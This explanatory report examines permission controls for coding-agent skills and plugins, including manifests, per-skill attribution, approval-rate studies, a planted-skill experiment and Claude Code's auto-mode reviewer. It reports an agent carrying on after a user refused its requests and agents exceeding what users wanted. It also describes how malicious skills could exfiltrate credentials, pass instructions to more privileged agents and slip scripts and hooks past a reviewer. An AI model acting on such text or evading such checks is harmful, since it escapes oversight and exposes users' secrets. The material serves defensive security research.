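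Pandey and colleagues propose that a marketplace or an independent assessor derive a profile from the files and sign it for that exact version. They haven't built such a system, and their scanner's labels show that the profile could be wrong. It would still be better than relying on an attacker to describe their own skill.

SkillScope, a research system by Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), also aims to give each skill only the privileges it needs. It starts by analysing the skill rather than asking for a manifest. According to Pandey and colleagues, a graph-based analysis picks out suspect skills, and SkillScope then replays tasks to check them. The work used 16,743 user tasks for skills from SkillsMP and ClawHub. The replays don't examine skills that the graph analysis missed. SkillGuard's hook checks calls from every loaded skill, but only against the manifest it has.

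### Broad permissions and child processes

The deploy skill is a hard case for SkillGuard because its purpose is uploading. Its manifest has to include `web.post`, so a version of `release.sh` that also posts the project's passwords to a stranger needs no extra capability. Pan and colleagues report the same failure with an email skill, where an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox used the permissions the skill already needed to send ordinary messages. They suggest limiting network permissions to particular domains, which would stop the password theft but not an attack that only changes what the agent writes, such as one in their tests that replaced politically sensitive words in a document.

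A broad Bash permission causes similar trouble in Claude Code. The specification's example, `Bash(git:*)`, allows every git command there, including ones with the `-c` option, which can make git start another program. Claude Code splits compound commands, so permission for `git status` doesn't extend to a `curl` command joined to it with `&&`. SkillGuard's analysis can narrow a broad shell permission further, but it depends on a language model reading the script correctly. SkillInject appeared before SkillGuard, so its attacks weren't designed to evade that model's analysis.

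The analysis also happens before the script starts, so if `release.sh` downloads a helper and runs it, the small agent can read the download command but not the downloaded program. Once the helper is running, it can open files and start further processes without making a tool call, so no hook runs that could stop it. An operating-system sandbox can still confine those processes. A manifest could help someone choose the sandbox's limits, but it can't replace them.

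### Which skill caused the call

Limits for single skills need a way to attribute each action to a skill. Consider a session with both deploy and a code formatter that has no reason to use the network. SkillGuard's session record notes which manifest supplied each permission, but Pan and colleagues describe no step that identifies which skill led to a call. Ignoring constraints and deny entries, the permitted set is

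*P* = *B* ∪ *M*(deploy) ∪ *M*(formatter) ∪ *G*

where *B* is the default permissions, each *M* is one skill's manifest and *G* is what the user has granted. The upload permission is in *P* because deploy needs it. If the formatter's instructions tell the agent to post the source code somewhere, that call matches too. Each added skill can therefore widen what the others may do.

Claude Code's pre-approvals have the same weakness. A user can start several skills in one message, such as `/formatter /deploy`. Anthropic ties the pre-approval to the turn, so if deploy lists `Bash(curl *)`, a `curl` command from the formatter's instructions would presumably also run without a permission prompt. Starting the skills in separate messages helps only partly, because the formatter's instructions are still in the context when deploy's pre-approval takes effect.

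A client can't fix this by having the model label each call with a skill's name. A malicious skill could contain instructions to use another skill's name, and sometimes two skills contribute to the same command.

Giving each skill its own agent is more promising, and Claude Code already has a feature for it. A skill with `context: fork` in its header runs in a separate helper agent that has no access to the conversation. The `agent` field selects the kind of helper, such as the built-in Explore, which has only read-only tools. If the formatter and deploy skills ran in separate helpers, a client could apply different limits to each and identify which helper had made a call.

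Claude Code's version doesn't yet reliably limit a stranger's skill, because the skill's author chooses whether to use it and which helper to run. The helper's answer also returns to the main conversation, so a malicious skill could use it to pass instructions to an agent with more access. To make this a security control, the client would have to let the user or an administrator impose the helper and its tools, and treat the answer as untrusted text.

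## How carefully people grant permissions

Most of the mechanisms described so far, such as Claude Code's details pane and OpenClaw's consent step, end in a question to the user. The protection these questions provide depends on how people answer them.

Research on how people grant permissions to coding agents is recent, and nearly all of it concerns prompts that appear while the agent is working. The 2026 studies counted approvals, planted dangerous requests and asked developers about their habits. None measured whether people read a plugin's list of components or capabilities before installing it, or how often they reject a plugin that asks for too much. The closest evidence comes from phone apps.

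### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

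The rate can't establish that by itself. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. A perfect reviewer refuses that one and approves 99.9% of the total, while someone who approves everything without looking scores 100%. More generally, let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *r* the share of harmful requests that the reviewer refuses, and *f* the share of harmless ones that the reviewer refuses. The approval rate is then

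1 − *hr* − (1 − *h*)*f*

If one request in 1,000 is harmful (*h* = 0.001), refusing every harmful request (*r* = 1) instead of none (*r* = 0) lowers the approval rate by a tenth of a percentage point. The approval rate depends almost entirely on *f*, the share of harmless requests that people refuse, perhaps because they would rather do the step another way. A user who approves 97% of requests refuses 30 in 1,000 and could still approve the harmful one. Judging how carefully people grant permissions therefore requires measuring *r*, which is possible only if we know which requests were harmful.

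Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. So people do read some dialogs. But a plan contains far more to disagree with than a single command, and users usually reject plans because they want different work done, not because they spotted a danger.

The 97% figure also excludes commands that never triggered a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line client had written at least one allow rule for shell commands. Some of these rules permit any shell command. Many more permit an interpreter, as `Bash(python:*)` does, which has the same effect because a Python script can start any other program. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed.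 If deploy's upload script were written in Python, it would run without a prompt for any user with the `Bash(python:*)` rule.

### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic did measure *r*, in a controlled experiment. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment, and they knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the answer. (Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved.)

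Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused permission. Anthropic's automated reviewer, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had refused. About 110 commands got past both.

The refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This gives some support to Metere's assertion that people who face many prompts end up approving them all. It isn't conclusive, because testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

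The result deserves some caution because Anthropic had reason to favour the product it was testing, and published the result in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default. The testers also had none of their own code or credentials at stake, which probably made them less careful than they'd be at work, although being watched could have made them more careful. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the same testers refused harmless commands. Even so, if real developers refused harmful commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve more than half of them.

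Two smaller studies outside coding found more refusals. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 unpaid volunteers reviewed requests from an agent handling email, documents and purchases. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. The table shows how participants performed with ordinary prompts.

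| Study | Harmful or unauthorised requests | Share refused |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Anthropic | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The three tests differ too much to compare directly. For example, Yan's counted phoning the airport to confirm a flight as an unauthorised action, though 30 of 34 people approved it and many would welcome it. Still, the order of the results is plausible, because people soon had reason to look for bad requests when a third or a half of them were bad. A developer who meets one bad request in several hundred gets no such practice, and Anthropic's test is the closest of the three to that situation.

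### Experience and automatic approval

People also change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers interactive Claude Code use by people who signed up after September 19, 2025. At that time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. Anthropic reports that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%.

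Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%. Experienced users may therefore have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. This is a sensible way to catch an agent that has misunderstood the task, but it works poorly against a malicious plugin, because a script can copy a password file before the user notices the command.

Developers' accounts suggest that they mostly watch for misunderstandings. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 34% said they did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

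### What developers say about their approvals

Wu and colleagues also asked the developers how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review, and 64% said they often did so for at least one kind. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools. Plugins add many of those connected tools, and stolen data leaves the machine over the network.

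Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a gap that could easily be chance. The exception was developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line views of what changed). They were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action, including destructive commands and reading secrets, without close review. A diff gives a reviewer something definite to check, unlike a command such as `bash scripts/release.sh`.

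Of the developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association held after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear of more incidents and approve more actions. This suggests that awareness training may be a weak remedy, though a survey taken at one time can't establish whether developers heard of the problems before or after they began approving things without close review.

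These are self-reports, and approving a familiar action at a glance can be reasonable. The researchers didn't ask about allow rules, so a developer who pre-approved every routine command and read the remaining prompts closely might look more careful than one who pre-approved nothing.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third of respondents also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". The 47.7% seems high next to the 13.6% in Anthropic's test, but the two studies involved different people, and careful reading doesn't guarantee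 a correct judgement.

The rules of thumb that participants described are more useful than the totals because they suggest which attacks would get through. Of the participants, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access, and 76.6% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain privileges. Two-thirds were less willing to approve something that didn't fit the task. These habits help against an agent's mistakes but are less suited to stopping theft, which starts with reading files. A malicious deploy plugin would send out passwords during an upload that the user had requested. Sharing sensitive data was something 61.7% said they would never allow. Of the common habits, only this refusal bears directly on that attack, and it works only if the prompt shows which files the script will read.

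Refusing a request may not prevent the action either. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on with the task. He couldn't tell whether its new approach avoided what he had refused.

### AIR Security's planted skill

People decide what to install earlier, and the best-known experiment on that decision came from AIR Security, the startup that later disclosed Plugin4Shell. The company built a skill called `brand-landingpage`, which it presented as a way to design web pages with Google's Stitch tool, and tried to make it look trustworthy (The Hacker News, 2026).

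AIR Security first offered the skill to a repository that already held 156 skills and had around 36,000 GitHub stars. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, so it appeared under that repository's star count. The company then bought an Instagram ad aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers.

The skill included an instruction to install a "Stitch SDK" by following the steps at `stitch-design.ai`, a domain AIR Security owned. At first the domain led to Google's real documentation. Once enough people had installed the skill, the company changed the page to instructions for downloading and running a script. The script emailed the user's address to AIR Security and did nothing else. The company counted those emails and says it reached roughly 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts.

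Every scanner the company tried had passed the skill. Gen Agent Trust Hub's audit *brand-landingpage* (2026) rated a skill of that name safe on May 2, though it noted that the skill ran commands and fetched outside software.

The experiment is good evidence about how people find and choose skills, since borrowed stars and an advertisement were enough to get a stranger's package onto a large number of machines. It is much weaker evidence about carelessness. A user who opened `SKILL.md` before installing would have seen a link to what was then genuine documentation. The best clue was that the link's domain was not `stitch.withgoogle.com`, where Google hosts the tool, but a designer who had never used Stitch had little reason to know that address.

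The number of agents that ran the script is almost no evidence of how carefully people grant permissions. Before the script could run, the agent had to fetch a page and execute a download, and many clients ask for approval of at least one of those steps by default. The count doesn't distinguish people who approved such a prompt from people whose settings or client never showed one. The number of agents that loaded the skill is also unknown. If it was 30,000, nearly all of their users let the script run, but if it was 300,000, most stopped it or never reached that step.

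The 26,000 figure comes only from AIR Security, which was launching a managed skill marketplace and promoted it at the end of its account of the experiment. The venture firm Sequoia Capital repeats the number in *Partnering with Air* but adds no independent evidence. AIR Security later wrote that it had "seized control" of the agents, which is a strong description of collecting email addresses, though a harmful script could have used the same route. The method is better supported than the total. According to The Next Web, the security firm Trail of Bits had bypassed ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and three others three weeks earlier.

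### Phones, browsers and connected accounts

Early Android users made the whole permission decision at installation, much as users of plugin marketplaces do now. They saw a list of permissions and could either accept all of them or not install the app. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of the online group correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions meant.

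Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, recorded when apps on 36 people's phones used their permissions, then asked the owners about particular cases. The owners wanted to block over a third of the requests, and their answers depended on what they had been doing at the time, which a list of permissions shown at installation cannot anticipate. Since 2015, Android has asked about sensitive permissions when an app tries to use them. Salerno and colleagues summarise research on browser warnings and consent dialogs, which found that wording and layout change people's answers and that people pay less attention as prompts are repeated.

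OAuth, the system behind "allow this app to access your Google account", raises a different problem because one approval gives an app lasting access. Balash, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked people to review the apps connected to their Google accounts. Participants worried most about access to personal details such as email addresses, and less about wide access to their mail, calendars or stored files. The researchers suspect that people assumed Google had vetted the apps. A listing in Anthropic's or OpenAI's directory could easily lead people to make the same assumption about a plugin.

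Developers are better placed than the average phone owner to understand a command, since most of them know what `curl` does. But Salerno and colleagues point out that Android's permissions covered a fixed set of resources, whereas an agent composes new commands as it works, and the developer has to judge both what each one does and whether it fits the task. Developers also see far more prompts. Anthropic describes dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, while a phone owner in 2012 might have installed a few apps in a month.

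If anything, the comparison with Android is too favorable to plugin installation. Android enforced its permission list, so the 17% who looked at it learned limits that an app could not exceed, whereas Claude Code's details pane doesn't show enforced limits.

### Better prompts

Hossain and colleagues tested whether people decide better when the permission prompt tells them more, showing a different version to each of four groups of 20. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent, misled by a malicious note, copies the raw invoices into `report.csv` and asks to send that file to the auditor, a request that looks normal on its own.

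| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool and its inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instruction and a log of every step as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

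Adding facts accounted for most of the improvement. The last version included a one-sentence statement of the consequence, such as "the attachment contains raw invoice rows", with links to the steps that supported it. After adjustment, it performed 7.9 percentage points better than the plain log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so the difference may be due to chance.

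A similar prompt for deploy would show that `release.sh` is about to send the site and a file called `.env` to two addresses. A client can't produce that prompt without information about what the script will do, which the researchers supplied in the study. In practice, their automated monitor would have to find that information. In a separate test, it detected 89.2% of the violations.

The better, more detailed prompts also take developers twice as long, at 33 seconds each. A hundred of them would take 55 minutes of a developer's day, compared with 27 for the short version. Few people would keep that up, so detailed prompts are practical only if they are rare.

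### Fewer prompts

A sandbox reduces permission prompts because the client can run confined commands without asking. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut these prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code. It also acknowledges that someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and that any task that needs the host machine or the network, as Deploy does every time it runs, breaks the isolation.

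Yan's study gives reason to doubt that people who see fewer prompts read each one more carefully. One group of 34 people approved or denied all 18 actions in the simulated day. For another group of 44, a model approved eight routine actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the assigned task. This filtering was close to ideal, since it removed most of the routine actions and none of the bad ones. Yet this group approved 46.1% of the bad actions, slightly more than the 40.3% in the group that saw everything.

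A third group of 35 set rules before the day began, choosing allow, ask or never for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They saw 10.9 prompts on average and did worst, blocking 97 of 245 bad actions (39.6%). They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, so the rules weren't too permissive, but they then approved two-thirds of the bad actions they were asked about. Perhaps having written the rules made them feel protected. Part of the gap comes from who saw the prompts, because the people most opposed to an action had already ruled it out with "never". Yan also added people to fill this group after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison.

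An 18-action session is too short for much fatigue to set in, so fewer prompts may still help someone who would otherwise face 200. But the study does undercut the idea that people will answer a prompt well if it is well chosen. "Never" rules blocked every action they covered, while people approved most of the actions that "ask" rules made them review.

### Automatic approval

In auto mode, Claude Code makes most of these decisions instead of the user. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans since August 14, 2026, unless the user or an administrator has chosen another mode. Claude Code reads and edits files within the project without review. A separate model reviews shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools, and either allows them or blocks them and tells the agent to find another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session,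 Claude Code starts asking the user again. Auto mode also ignores the broad allow rules that many users have written.

In Anthropic's tests, an early version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The 17% figure is the most realistic but also the least precise, because it is based on only 52 cases.

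The base rate of harmful commands matters for an automated reviewer too. If one command in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer with these error rates will, on average, stop 0.83 harmful commands and wrongly block about four harmless ones per 1,000, so roughly five blocks in six are mistakes. That would be intolerable if each mistake interrupted a person. In auto mode, the agent usually just tries another approach, so an overcautious reviewer is less disruptive than overcautious prompting.

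Evidence from real use is weaker than evidence from the experiment with testers. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and a model graded the sessions. In another test, no attacks hidden in web pages and other content succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded with permissions bypassed and no reviewer, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves.

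Because of its design, auto mode can't review some of the code that plugins run. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or the agent's explanations, so neither a malicious web page nor the agent can persuade it to approve an action. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the reviewer can check the script because its contents appear in a tool call. If deploy supplies `release.sh` ready-made, the reviewer would presumably receive only the command that starts it. It might still block the command as untrusted code, but it couldn't judge what the script does. Hooks and local servers start without a tool call, so the reviewer doesn't check them at all.

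Anthropic describes auto mode as an improvement for people who would otherwise skip permissions, and says that it shouldn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. That seems right. The experiment suggests that few people review carefully for long, so auto mode is probably the safer default for most people, but it may be less safe for the few who do keep reviewing carefully.

### Decisions by administrators

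An organisation can also make the decision itself instead of leaving it to the person in the middle of a task. Findings by Wu and colleagues support this, because how much freedom agents got depended far more on the developer than on the kind of work. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in their ratings, while differences between activities such as testing, planning and security accounted for 2.1%. Two colleagues working on the same production system may therefore supervise their agents very differently, and the company's exposure depends on the less careful one. The researchers recommend that teams agree on which actions may go ahead, which need approval and who checks the effects.

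Claude Code administrators can set the permission mode for everyone, turn auto mode off, and restrict marketplaces and hooks. Garner Health, a customer Anthropic cites, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Gusto, another cited customer, adopted it because permission fatigue was pushing engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

These are a vendor's customer stories, and none of the 2026 studies compared administrators' decisions with users'. The argument for having administrators decide is that they do so once for hundreds of people, can take an afternoon to read deploy's hook, and aren't waiting for a website to go live. An administrator who approves every plugin that staff request would add little besides delay. Strict rules also create a problem if developers respond by installing the plugin on a personal machine. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues'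 survey logged or audited what their agents did, so many teams would have no record they could use to check whether their rules were working.
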